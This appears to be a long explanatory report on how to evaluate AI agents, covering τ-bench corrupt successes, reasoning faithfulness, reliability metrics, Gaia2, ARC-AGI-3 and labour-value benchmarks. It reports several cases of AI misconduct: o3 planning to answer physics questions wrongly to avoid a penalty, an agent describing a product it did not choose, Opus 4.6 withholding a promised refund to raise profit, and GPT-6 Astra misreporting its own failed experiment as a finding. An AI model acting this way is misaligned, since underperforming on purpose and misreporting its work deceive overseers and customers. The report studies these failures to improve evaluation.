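Planted faults may be easier or harder to spot than an agent's own. *Phantom Merge* (2026) uses real runs, in which a shopping agent sometimes chooses one product and describes another to the customer. People annotated 2,000 trajectories by comparing each claim about the chosen product with the evidence for that product and for the others. The final test set contains 156 mistaken claims and 118 correct ones, so it can measure both a detector's misses and its false alarms. Annotating trajectories this way takes far more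 work than reviewing only the flagged cases.

Another weakness is that every violation counts equally. In one airline run, a customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel her ticket, which the policy didn't allow. GPT-5 correctly refused, then found her a new flight at an accurate price. But it had earlier tried to transfer her to a colleague after she asked it not to, and the run failed the intent check. The formula gives that run a zero, the same score as Mistral's $209 charge. Cao and colleagues suggest weighting the gates by operational risk in future. The corrupt share currently includes every success with a violation, and many of those violations may be minor.

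The same run also exposed faults in the benchmark. The customer agreed to the new flight in the message that ended the conversation, so GPT-5 had no chance to book it. If it had booked the flight, it would have failed the task, because the answer key treated any change to the database as an error.

There may be many more such faults. Kirgis and colleagues found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks in the original airline set. In nine of them, the answer key conflicted with the policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbids. An agent can pass such a task only by breaking a rule, so every pass is a corrupt success. Experts don't fully agree on which tasks are faulty. Cuadron and colleagues flagged 24, including 20 of the 25 that Kirgis and colleagues found.

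Cao and colleagues seem to have used all 50 airline tasks. GPT-5 had 32 corrupt successes and its success rate fell by 0.16, which fits 200 runs, or four per task. If the nine contradictory tasks were included unchanged, they would account for up to 36 runs per agent, more than GPT-5's 32 corrupt successes. It is unclear whether they were, because the two papers number their tasks differently. For example, Task 45 concerns a travel certificate in one and the family emergency in the other. The detailed cases come from tasks whose answer keys agree with the policy, so faulty tasks can't explain all the corrupt successes.

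One could easily find out how much they matter by recalculating the corrupt shares on tasks that have passed an audit. Princeton HAL, a group that runs agent leaderboards, describes a cleaned airline set of 26 tasks on its *Benchmark* page. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, has also corrected tasks in both domains, in a release it dates to 18 March 2026, after the experiment.

Corrupt success is clearly common in these runs, with confirmed examples for all three agents. The shares are much less certain, because missed cases would make them too low and faulty tasks would make them too high. They also describe models from 2025, so a shop choosing an agent now would need to measure the shares itself.

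### Whether written reasoning shows what drove the behaviour

Procedure-Aware Evaluation judges what an agent did and told the user, so it can't detect when an agent reached the right result through faulty reasoning. Cao and colleagues suggest also recording the reasoning text, but that would help only if the text is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its decision.

In one of their own cases, Cao and colleagues report that Kimi told a customer a 23:00 flight left at 5 p.m., even though its reasoning had converted the time correctly. A grader marking the reasoning would have found no error in the conversion, but the customer would have arrived at the airport six hours early.

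Researchers often test faithfulness by adding a hint that points to a particular answer. When the hint changes the model's choice, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which models trained with reinforcement learning to reason acknowledged relying on such hints less than 20% of the time.

*Lie to Me* (2026) describes a more favourable result. A test of three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, found them substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, but it used only one kind of hint and one set of exam questions.

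A second group of tests interferes with the reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists four versions: asking for the answer before any reasoning, inserting a mistake into the reasoning, rewording it, and replacing it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same with filler, the model didn't need the reasoning text. If an inserted mistake changes the answer, the text has some influence on the answer.

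These tests measure different things. Reasoning can be unnecessary for reaching an answer and still accurately explain why the answer is right. It can also influence the answer but omit a hint that influenced the answer more. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* argues that how the written reasoning affects the answer depends on the difficulty of the task. A refund agent may therefore not need its written reasoning for a routine request, but depend on it when several conditions interact.

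Most of these experiments concern questions with a single answer, so the shop can't use the 20% figure to estimate how often an agent using tools leaves out its real reasons. The experiments do show that a convincing explanation is weak evidence of how the agent decided. It can also distort the other scores. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that judges that trust an agent's reasoning text can give misleading verdicts when someone manipulates that text. An evaluator can check for this by grading the same trajectories with and without the reasoning. If the scores for actions or outcomes change, the judge is responding to the agent's account of its work.

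Reasoning text is more useful for finding problems than for awarding marks. Kirgis and colleagues cite a run in which OpenAI's model o3 wrote that it should deliberately answer physics questions incorrectly, because it expected a penalty for doing too well. An evaluator who saw only the answers would probably have concluded that the model was bad at physics. A statement like that justifies a closer look, but its absence from another run doesn't show that the model had no such motive.

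The shop could therefore leave the reasoning text out of the total score and have a clerk read the runs where that text contradicts the log. Marks would depend on facts recorded in the log, such as whether the agent had the result of the eligibility check before it paid. If the agent wrote that the customer was eligible but never ran the check, it should lose those marks, however good its argument was.

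## Scoring how an agent copes with change and error

Logs also record what an agent does when something goes wrong. In the refund case, the payment tool might time out, the customer might remember halfway through that she used a different card, or "refund my last order" might refer to either of two orders from the same day. Evaluators can't observe flexibility or caution directly, so they have to score adaptive behaviour by how the agent responds to events like these.

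### Responses an evaluator can observe

Four situations cover most of what a shop would want to test. In each, the agent can react too little or too much.

| Situation | Good response in the log | Overreaction |
|---|---|---|
| A tool fails | Checks whether the action took effect, then retries, finds another route or reports the problem | Retries without limit |
| A fact changes | Redoes the steps that the new fact affects and keeps the rest | Starts again, or changes plan over an irrelevant message |
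| The request is ambiguous | Asks before changing any record | Asks about things the records already settle |
| The agent is unsure | Hands the case to a clerk before paying | Hands over routine cases |

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that an agent behaves reliably when it detects a gap in its reasoning and abstains or calls a person, and that evaluators should count this as a success. They list endless retries and late escalation among the failures. But the shop can't give full credit for every handover, because an agent that sent every refund to a clerk would then get a perfect score.

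The shop therefore needs to test the agent on clear requests as well as ambiguous ones. If an agent asks a question on 18 of 20 ambiguous requests and 2 of 20 clear ones, it can tell them apart. An agent that asks on all 20 ambiguous requests and 15 of the clear ones scores higher on the ambiguous requests but would annoy most customers.

### Changing one condition at a time

To measure how well an agent copes, the evaluator runs a set of tasks several times under normal conditions. The evaluator then changes one thing, such as making the payment tool time out once, and repeats the tasks the same number of times. If two things changed at once, the evaluator could not tell which one caused a drop in performance.

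Suppose the shop runs ten tasks five times each. The agent passes 40 of the 50 runs normally and 30 when the payment tool fails, a loss of 20 percentage points. Repeating the tasks matters because the agent's results vary from run to run. If every run had an 80% chance of success, two sets of 50 runs under the same conditions would differ by more than 4 points about half the time.

The loss doesn't show what happened in the 20 failed runs. The agent may have told the customer about the problem and called a clerk in 8 of them, and told her the money was on its way in the other 12. For each run, the shop should record whether the agent met the fault, noticed it, tried a sensible remedy and told the truth about the result. The shop can then report separately the share of faults the agent recovered from and the share it safely handed to a clerk.

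### Princeton's reliability study

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of test to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models date from March 2024 (Claude 3 Haiku) to May 2026 (Gemini 3.5 Flash). The Princeton University team presented the study at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

The agents worked on two benchmarks. The team used the 165 validation questions from GAIA, which require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The team also used 26 tasks from τ-bench, all from its airline set, and excluded the 24 that Cuadron and colleagues had flagged as faulty.

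Each agent ran every task five times under normal conditions. The team set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it, so that deliberate randomness in word choice would not account for the differences. It then tested three changes:

- **Rewording:** GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of real users, with abbreviations and typing errors.
- **Faults:** a program triggered timeouts, server errors and similar failures on 20% of calls.
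- **New formats:** the tools returned renamed fields, different date formats and differently structured replies.

After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the trajectory for broken rules. The results are used to calculate twelve measures in four groups.

| Group | Measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same result; same mix of actions; same order of actions; similar cost and time |
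| Robustness | Success kept under faults; under new formats; under rewording |
| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score |
| Safety | Share of tasks without a violation; severity of the violations |

### Working the formulas

Outcome consistency measures whether repeated runs of a task end the same way. If a share $p$ of the runs on a task succeed, the task scores $(2p - 1)^2$, which is 1 when all runs succeed or all fail, and 0 when half succeed. Outcome consistency is the average of these scores over all tasks.

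Two agents can both succeed 60% of the time but differ in consistency. One always solves the same six of ten tasks and always fails the other four, so every $p$ is 1 or 0 and its consistency is 1. The other solves each task in three runs out of five, so every task scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)² and its consistency is 0.04. The shop could give the first agent the six kinds of refund it handles and keep the other four for clerks, but no such division would help with the second agent, because it fails at every kind in two runs out of five.

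Unlike pass^k, this measure also rewards an agent for failing every time. An agent that always solves one task in ten and always fails the rest scores 1, despite a success rate of 10%. An agent that always solves five of the ten tasks and solves each of the other five in three runs out of five has a success rate of 80% but a consistency of only 0.52. Consistency can therefore fall for a while as an agent improves, because it starts to solve some of the time tasks that it used to fail every time.

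With only five runs per task, chance also has a large effect on measured consistency. If the second agent had a 60% chance of success on every run, it would still succeed in all five runs on some tasks and in only one on others, and its measured consistency would average about 0.23.

Trajectory consistency has two measures, which compare the mix of actions and their order in each pair of runs. Suppose the refund agent verifies the customer, finds the order, reads the policy, pays and replies. In another run, it reads the policy before finding the order. Both runs have the same mix of actions, so the first measure is 1. Each run has five steps, and turning one sequence into the other takes two edits, so the second measure is 1 − 2/5, or 0.6. Resource consistency falls as cost, time and the number of calls vary more. If the standard deviation of each is half its average, resource consistency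 is $e^{-0.5}$, or 0.61.

Robustness is the success rate under the changed condition divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1. In the shop example, the success rate falls from 80% to 60%, so robustness is 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. A fall from 40% to 30% also gives 0.75, because the measure is meant to separate robustness from ability.

For predictability, calibration checks whether stated confidence matches the success rate, and discrimination checks whether the agent is more confident about its successes than its failures. The Brier score combines them. If $c_i$ is the stated confidence and $y_i$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, then

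$$P_{\text{Brier}} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2.$$

Suppose two agents each succeed on six tasks out of ten, and calibration and Brier score are both scaled so that 1 is best. The first agent reports 60% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.76, and nobody can use its confidence to decide which results to check. The second reports 95% for its six successes and 30% for its four failures. Its calibration is worse, at 0.85, but its Brier score is 0.96, and someone could find all its failures by checking the results with low confidence.

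Discrimination determines how much a shop gains from letting an agent defer. If an agent gets 80 of 100 refunds right and a clerk takes the 20 it is least sure of, informative confidence ratings might send the clerk 15 of the 20 errors. The agent would then be right on 75 of the remaining 80, or 94%. With uninformative ratings, the clerk would catch about four errors, and the agent would be right on 80% of the rest.

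Safety combines how often the agent breaks a rule with how bad the violations are:

$$R_{\text{safety}} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \text{mean severity}.$$

Low, medium and high severity count as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. An agent that breaks a rule in 5% of runs with a mean severity of 0.5 still gets a high safety score, 1 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975. If its consistency, robustness and predictability were all 0.75, adding safety to the average would raise its overall score from 0.75 to 0.81. Rabanser and colleagues therefore average only the other three groups and treat safety as a separate constraint.

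The severity scale is lenient. The judge's instructions rate exposure of personal data as high severity, at 6 to 8 out of 10, but the conversion counts those scores as medium. A shop would probably prefer to fail an agent outright for such a violation.

### What the study found

Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only slightly while success rates rose steadily. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools makes it easier for agents to behave the same way each time.

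Outcome consistency stayed low, even for the latest models. Agents chose similar kinds of action across runs but varied their order. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, which the team attributes to large models having more ways to solve a task. Another possible explanation is that the formula counts repeated failure on a task as consistency, which raises the scores of weak agents.

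Calibration improved clearly in recent models, especially Anthropic's. On τ-bench, the agents were still badly overconfident, and for most of them, accepting only the most confident answers worked no better than choosing at random. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, which did modestly better. On GAIA, the agents became better at estimating their overall success rate (calibration) but not at spotting their own failures (discrimination).

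The overall predictability score uses the Brier score alone, which depends partly on ability. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time and always reports 95% confidence scores 0.95 without identifying any failures. Some of the measured improvement in predictability may therefore just reflect higher success rates. The agents also gave their confidence ratings after finishing the task. A clerk could use low ratings to choose which refunds to review, but a low rating doesn't establish that the agent would have stopped before paying.

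Many models remained sensitive to rewording, mostly on GAIA, where an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a different web search and never recover. The paraphrases are not perfectly equivalent, though. One published example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and a rewording names both France and Paris. That makes the task easier, so the test may understate the effect of wording in some cases.

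Faults, by contrast, seemed to do little harm. Most agents kept nearly all of their success rate, and Rabanser and colleagues conclude that models handle technical failures gracefully. Their fault procedure makes this conclusion doubtful. According to the published pseudocode, the program that triggers a fault then retries the call itself up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. The agent sees a failure only if all three retries fail, so the rate is

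$$0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 \approx 0.021,$$

or about 2% of calls. In a run with ten calls, the agent would have about an 81% chance of never seeing a fault. If the experiment followed the pseudocode, the high scores show mainly that agents do well when something else repairs the faults for them.

Recent models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, and most of the violations were minor. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind.

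The study covers only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that other scaffolds could produce quite different profiles. A language model judged safety. Setting the temperature to zero may also have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in use. More capable models have appeared since, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

### Adapting or repeating the same path

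An evaluator who rewards identical paths may penalise the flexibility that helps an agent cope with surprises. Trajectory consistency makes up a third of the consistency score and a ninth of the overall score. The study measures it under normal conditions, so an agent doesn't lose points for changing course after an injected fault. But normal conditions also vary between runs. On τ-bench, the simulated customer may phrase things differently each time, and on GAIA the agent uses the live web. An agent that responds sensibly will therefore take different paths.

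Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent with a fixed sequence of actions "may be easier to audit but less adaptive", but argue that the right amount of consistency depends on the use. Identical behaviour is valuable in an automated software pipeline but unwelcome in a brainstorming tool. Evaluators can change the weights, leave trajectory consistency out, or use it only to diagnose problems.

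The reply is reasonable, but including trajectories can change which agent scores higher. Suppose agent A scores 0.8 for outcomes, 0.9 for trajectories and 0.7 for resources, and agent B scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7. A leads on average by 0.80 to 0.70, but B leads by 0.80 to 0.75 if trajectories are left out. For refunds, the shop has little reason to reward identical paths, because it can check the log directly for violations of the few constraints that matter on the order of steps.

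### Gaia2: changing conditions in a simulated phone

Rerunning an ordinary benchmark with added faults takes little effort, but its tasks rarely require the agent to change its plan. *Gaia2*, a benchmark from Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) at Meta, builds changes into the tasks. The agent manages a simulated phone with 12 apps, including email, a calendar and a shop. Messages arrive and time passes while the model is still generating its answer.

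Of the 1,120 scenarios, 800 are original and fall into five categories. One category tests plain searching, and another tests carrying out instructions. In the ambiguity category, the request is unclear, contradictory or impossible, and the agent should ask for clarification. In the adaptability category, something changes during the task. For example, a friend who is due to view a property with the user may suggest another time, and the agent must update the calendar. In the time category, the agent must act on deadlines, for example by ordering a cab if nobody replies within three minutes.

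The other 320 scenarios are two modified versions of each scenario in a subset of 160. The first version adds noise, meaning random tool failures, changed tool definitions and irrelevant events such as spam. The second replaces the apps with agents that the main agent must work through.

The scoring program compares every action that changes something with a list written by people. How much the agent reads does not affect the score. The agent must use the right tools the right number of times, with the right details. Actions that depend on earlier ones must come after them, and timed actions must happen within a set tolerance. A language model judges free text, such as messages. On 450 hand-labelled runs, the program's verdicts matched the human labels 98% of the time, compared with 72% for a language model judging alone.

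A Gaia2 scenario still ends in pass or fail, and the score is the average over three runs. The rule on the number of actions seems to leave no room for self-correction. If an agent enters the wrong time in the calendar, then notices and fixes it, the extra action would apparently fail the run. Gaia2 therefore tests adaptation to outside events better than recovery from the agent's own errors.

| Agent | Search | Ambiguity | Adaptability | Time | Noise | Overall |
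|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 79.6% | 51.9% | 40.4% | 0.0% | 35.4% | 42.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) | 60.6% | 27.3% | 42.1% | 8.5% | 31.2% | 37.8% |

GPT-5 was much better at handling unclear requests, but the two models were about equal at responding to changes, so a single score for adaptability would hide a useful difference. GPT-5 scored zero on timed tasks largely because it was slow. When the simulation ignored the time GPT-5 spent generating text, the score rose to 34.4%.

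These results are also relevant to Princeton's finding about faults. GPT-5 averaged 48.2% over the five original categories and scored 35.4% under noise, which gives a robustness of about 0.73. This figure is rough because the 160 scenarios in the noise test may be easier or harder than the full set. It still suggests that agents, or at least the models of 2025, perform much worse when faults and distractions actually reach them. Nobody seems to have published Gaia2 scores for the models of late 2026.

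### ARC-AGI-3: counting actions against people

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well an agent adapts to an unfamiliar world. The agent plays abstract, turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid without being told the rules or the goal. It has to explore, work out how to win and revise its ideas when a move has an unexpected effect. The technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes 135 games, 110 of them kept private so that developers can't prepare for them.

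The score depends on how many levels the agent completes and how many actions it needs compared with people. Only moves that the game receives count as actions. Reasoning and internal tool calls don't, so the score measures how much experience the agent needed rather than how much computing it used.

The baseline comes from members of the public who played each game once. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, describes the study of 458 people. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player on each level, but one lucky early choice could set a standard that good play couldn't match. It now uses the median player among those who completed the level, or the slower of the two middle players if an even number completed it.

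Under the current rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, if the human baseline for level $l$ is $h_l$ actions and the agent takes $a_l$, the level score is

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right).$$

ARC Prize scores an agent on each level by dividing the baseline number of actions by the number the agent took, then squaring the result. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. ARC Prize raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115% so that very efficient play on some levels could make up for one slow level. The formula printed in the technical paper applies the limit before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the paper's text also gives a maximum of 115%.

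Later levels count for more, because each level's weight is its number. Suppose a game has five levels. An agent matches the baseline on the first three, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score is

$$\frac{1 + 2 + 3 + 4 \times 0.25}{1+2+3+4+5} = \frac{7}{15} \approx 47\%.$$

The agent's score for a game also can't exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight, here 10/15, or 67%, however efficiently it played them. The total score is the average of its scores across all games.

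A forum commenter, momom2, objects that the score is close to a binary test of matching the best human, because it heavily penalizes performance below the human level and hides performance above it. The baseline is actually the median of the players who finished, not the best human. In one public game, only 2 of 12 people completed the last level, and the slower of those two sets that level's baseline. "100% solvable by humans" therefore means that at least two people solved each game, not that a typical person would.

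Scores rose quickly in 2026. At the March launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays from two later models that also scored below 1%. These models could detect what a move did but drew wrong conclusions from it about how the game worked, and sometimes failed to revise them. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2% by July.

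In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's methods for managing context. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with OpenAI's methods, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with such a scaffold in the 4 December results. The best entry in the separate competition scored 72.56%.

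These results support part of momom2's objection, because an agent that needs half as many actions as people can get the same 100% as one that matches them. Once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected agents to solve games with far more actions than people needed. A model's score now depends mostly on whether it completes the levels.

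The games have fixed rules and clear goals, with no customers, policies or broken tools. A perfect score is strong evidence that an agent can learn an unfamiliar system by trying things, but it gives little evidence of whether a refund agent will check for a completed payment before retrying.

The 37-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores came from how the scaffolds handled memory. With the standard scaffold, the model keeps only the notes it writes down. The other scaffold also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI had already complained about the standard scaffold when an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% in the official test. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the company argued a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model, while ARC Prize wanted the same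 conditions for every provider.

Both scores are useful, but a shop needs the one for the scaffold it will run. The same issue may affect the Princeton results, because Rabanser and colleagues ran OpenAI's models through the older Chat Completions interface instead of the newer Responses interface that OpenAI used to retain reasoning. An agent that loses its reasoning after each step may repeat a failed call or forget why it changed its plan, so the evaluator could mistake a fault in the scaffold for a limit of the model.

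## Scoring the value delivered, with its cost and delay

An agent can reason soundly, follow the rules and recover from a failed payment, and still cost a shop more than the clerk it replaces. Evaluators have four main ways to estimate what an agent's work is worth: ask experts to compare it with a professional's, ask whether a client would accept it, let the agent run a simulated business, or measure what changes when a real firm uses the agent.

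### Comparison with a professional's work

OpenAI's GDPval (2025) takes its tasks from 44 occupations in the largest sectors of the American economy. A professional and a model each do the same task, and other professionals compare the two results without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored just under 50%.

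A score of 50% is slightly worse than parity, because ties count in the model's favour. If two equally skilled people tied on 20% of tasks, each would win or tie 60% of the time. A bigger weakness is that all losses count the same. A clumsily explained refund and a refund paid to a stranger would each count as one loss, though the second could cost the shop far more than a good explanation is worth.

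The choice of tasks also matters. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) argues that selecting domains by their share of the economy is a mistake, because many kinds of work can't justify the price of a leading model. Its benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks from 11 domains where the team expected such models to matter most, including chip design, law and finance. In late November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra led with 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 had 16.4%. These scores aren't comparable with GDPval's, which come from comparisons with a person's work. They also include tasks that the models' safety filters sometimes block, which is fair when measuring how useful a model is to a biologist but less fair when measuring how capable it is.

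Epoch AI tried a more direct comparison, using its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes 11 tasks it gave to six models, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting an average of 65% of the rubric items that apply to employees. All of the work would still have needed revision or been rejected if an employee had submitted it.

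An agent that meets 65% of the criteria may deliver much less than 65% of the value. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Someone who trusted the report would have drawn the wrong conclusion, however many other criteria the report met.

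Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard. But Epoch removes tasks from the test that models can already do. It dropped basic chart-making because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The results therefore cover only the remaining work and understate how much of the original job models can do.

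### Projects a client would accept

The Remote Labor Index uses work that clients have already paid for. According to The Decoder, it contains 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, from 358 freelancers. The projects include architecture, video, audio and data analysis. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes how people compare the agent's files with the paid professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good.

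When the index launched, the best agent automated 2.5% of projects. Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026, or 38 of the 240. In November the leading score rose to 41.3%, which *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) gives for Fable 5.2, along with about 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The last two differ by a single project, which is too little to show which is better. Fable 5.2 leads Claude Opus 5.5 by about 48 projects.

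The index gives no credit for a nearly finished project, although a freelancer might turn one into acceptable work in an hour. It also leaves cost out of the headline score. In the July test, the Center for AI Safety limited spending to $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. If every attempt had reached its limit, each accepted project would have cost about $950 with Fable 5 and $600 with Claude Opus 4.8. The average project in the index is worth $600. Actual spending was lower, because the limits were high enough for most projects to finish. But a client would also have had to check Fable 5's work to identify the 202 unacceptable projects.

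That inspection is hard to automate. The Center built an LLM judge that opened the files in professional software, and tuned it until its average for four earlier models matched the human graders' 3.3%. It then tried the judge on two newer models:

| Model | Human graders | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked models well but exaggerated how much of the work was acceptable. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted a good-looking picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured. A judge had to open the 3D model to notice the mismatch. GDPval's automated grader has a milder version of this problem. It agrees with experts about 5 percentage points less often than experts agree with each other.

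A client also cannot predict success from the size of the job. On this index, agents' success rate does not fall on projects that took people longer, so METR's method of summarising ability as a length of human working time fits the results poorly.

### Money earned in a simulated business

Andon Labs' Vending-Bench measures profit, so it doesn't need a human opinion. The agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine, which involves finding suppliers, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. In the second version, the business runs for a simulated year and the score is the final bank balance. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 in February 2026, and newer models have probably passed that.

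A bank balance reflects many small decisions, including errors whose cost a test of single tasks would miss. An agent that orders too much in March has less to spend in April. But the balance also depends on the simulation's invented customers and suppliers, so it can't be used to predict what the agent would earn in a real shop.

Scoring by profit can also reward misconduct. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, which left more money in the account. A shop that used a simulation like this would need the gates described earlier, so that a broken promise couldn't raise the score.

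### Effects in real firms

The fourth method measures what changed after people started using AI at work. Most of the evidence is about programmers, because their tools record nearly everything they do. These records make activity easy to count, but activity counts don't measure value.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang, in research that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. At the upper figure, each release took more than twice as much activity as before. Some of the extra work may have improved the releases, and some may have gone into experiments that nobody needed. The study is good evidence that activity overstates the growth in finished software, but it can't establish what each release was worth to its users.

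*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer did double, and the share that the firm later reverted did not rise, which is evidence against the extra changes being mostly worthless. But the order gave developers a reason to split their work into smaller pull requests, which would raise the count without adding anything useful. Since the share reverted stayed constant while the number of pull requests doubled, the number reverted also roughly doubled. A change that is never reverted can also need repair or fail to deliver the intended improvement.

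METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) answers a narrower question more clearly. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training program run faster, and METR randomly assigned each of them either Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

Everyone had the same task and METR measured the program's running time, so nobody could look productive by writing more code. Random assignment also makes it unlikely that the better researchers chose the better model. However, this was a pilot with one task, and it only compared two models. It can't show how much either improves on working without AI, or whether a faster program would have earned an employer more money.

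The refund shop could run a similar experiment by randomly sending half of its customers' requests to the agent and half to clerks, then comparing the total cost, the waiting time and the number of customers who complain again within a month. A test that checks only the final database would miss these complaints.

### What an accepted result costs

The cost of one run is what the shop pays for the model, its tools and the computer it runs on. The model is priced by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, so a refund conversation in which it reads 20,000 tokens and writes 3,000 costs $0.16 + $0.12, or $0.28. Prices change often, so an evaluator should keep the token counts and recalculate.

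The model's bill may be the smallest part of the total. Suppose a clerk reviews every result at a cost of $1, and each rejected result costs $10 to repair. With $c$ for the cost of a run and $a$ for the share of results that the clerk accepts, the average cost of a task is

$$C = c + 1 + 10(1-a).$$

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per run | $0.40 | $0.10 |
| Accepted | 90% | 70% |
| Review | $1.00 | $1.00 |
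| Average repair | $1.00 | $3.00 |
| **Cost per task** | **$2.40** | **$4.10** |

Agent B costs a quarter as much to run as Agent A, but its total cost per refund is $1.70 higher. If a clerk working alone would cost $3 per refund, A saves the shop 60 cents per refund and B loses it $1.10.

This ranking depends on the price of repair. B costs 30 cents less to run per task but needs 0.2 more repairs, so it would be the cheaper agent if a repair cost less than $1.50. The evaluator also has to say what happens to rejected work. Here the shop repairs it, so every task ends in an acceptable refund and the cost per accepted result is the cost per task. If the shop could discard rejected work instead, the cost per accepted result would be the cost of running and reviewing divided by the share accepted, which is $1.56 for A and $1.57 for B.

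The calculation so far assumes that the clerk catches every bad refund. Suppose she misses one in five, and each miss costs the shop $50. For A, 10% of refunds are bad, so she sends 8% for repair and lets 2% through. A's cost per task rises to $0.40 + $1 + $0.80 + $1, or $3.20, which is more than the clerk costs working alone. B's cost rises to $6.50.

A common way to save money is to try the cheap agent first and use the expensive one only when it fails. The shop would pay $1.10 to run and review B, then another $1.40 for the 30% of requests that go on to A. If A's failures were independent of B's, both would fail on 3% of requests, and the average cost would be $1.82. If A failed only on requests that B had also failed, both would fail on 10%, and the average cost would be $2.52, which is worse than using A alone. The shop therefore needs to run both agents on the same requests to measure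 how often both fail, because it can't calculate this from their separate success rates.

### How long people wait

End-to-end delay is the time from the customer's request to an acceptable result, including the agent's work, any wait for a clerk, review and repair. Suppose 90 of 100 refunds take three minutes and the other 10 wait 20 hours for a clerk. The average delay is about two hours, which is far from what any customer experienced. The median is three minutes, and the 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of refunds are finished, is 20 hours. A report that gave only the median would not show the 20-hour waits.

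Longer runs are more likely to include a slow tool call. If each call has a 1% chance of being slow, about 10% of runs with ten calls will include at least one. An evaluator should therefore measure the slowest cases on complete runs, because adding up typical times for the separate steps would make the agent look faster than it is.

Published figures are usually averages. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. These times are simulated, so a customer's wait could differ. Still, Astra is the easy choice on these two measures because it was both faster and more accurate.

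Other cases require judging how much a delay matters. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) cites measurements by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, whose index Fable 5.2 led. The model averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task, with more than four minutes before it began to answer. Overnight analysis of legal documents could easily accommodate that delay, but a customer waiting in a chat window would probably leave.

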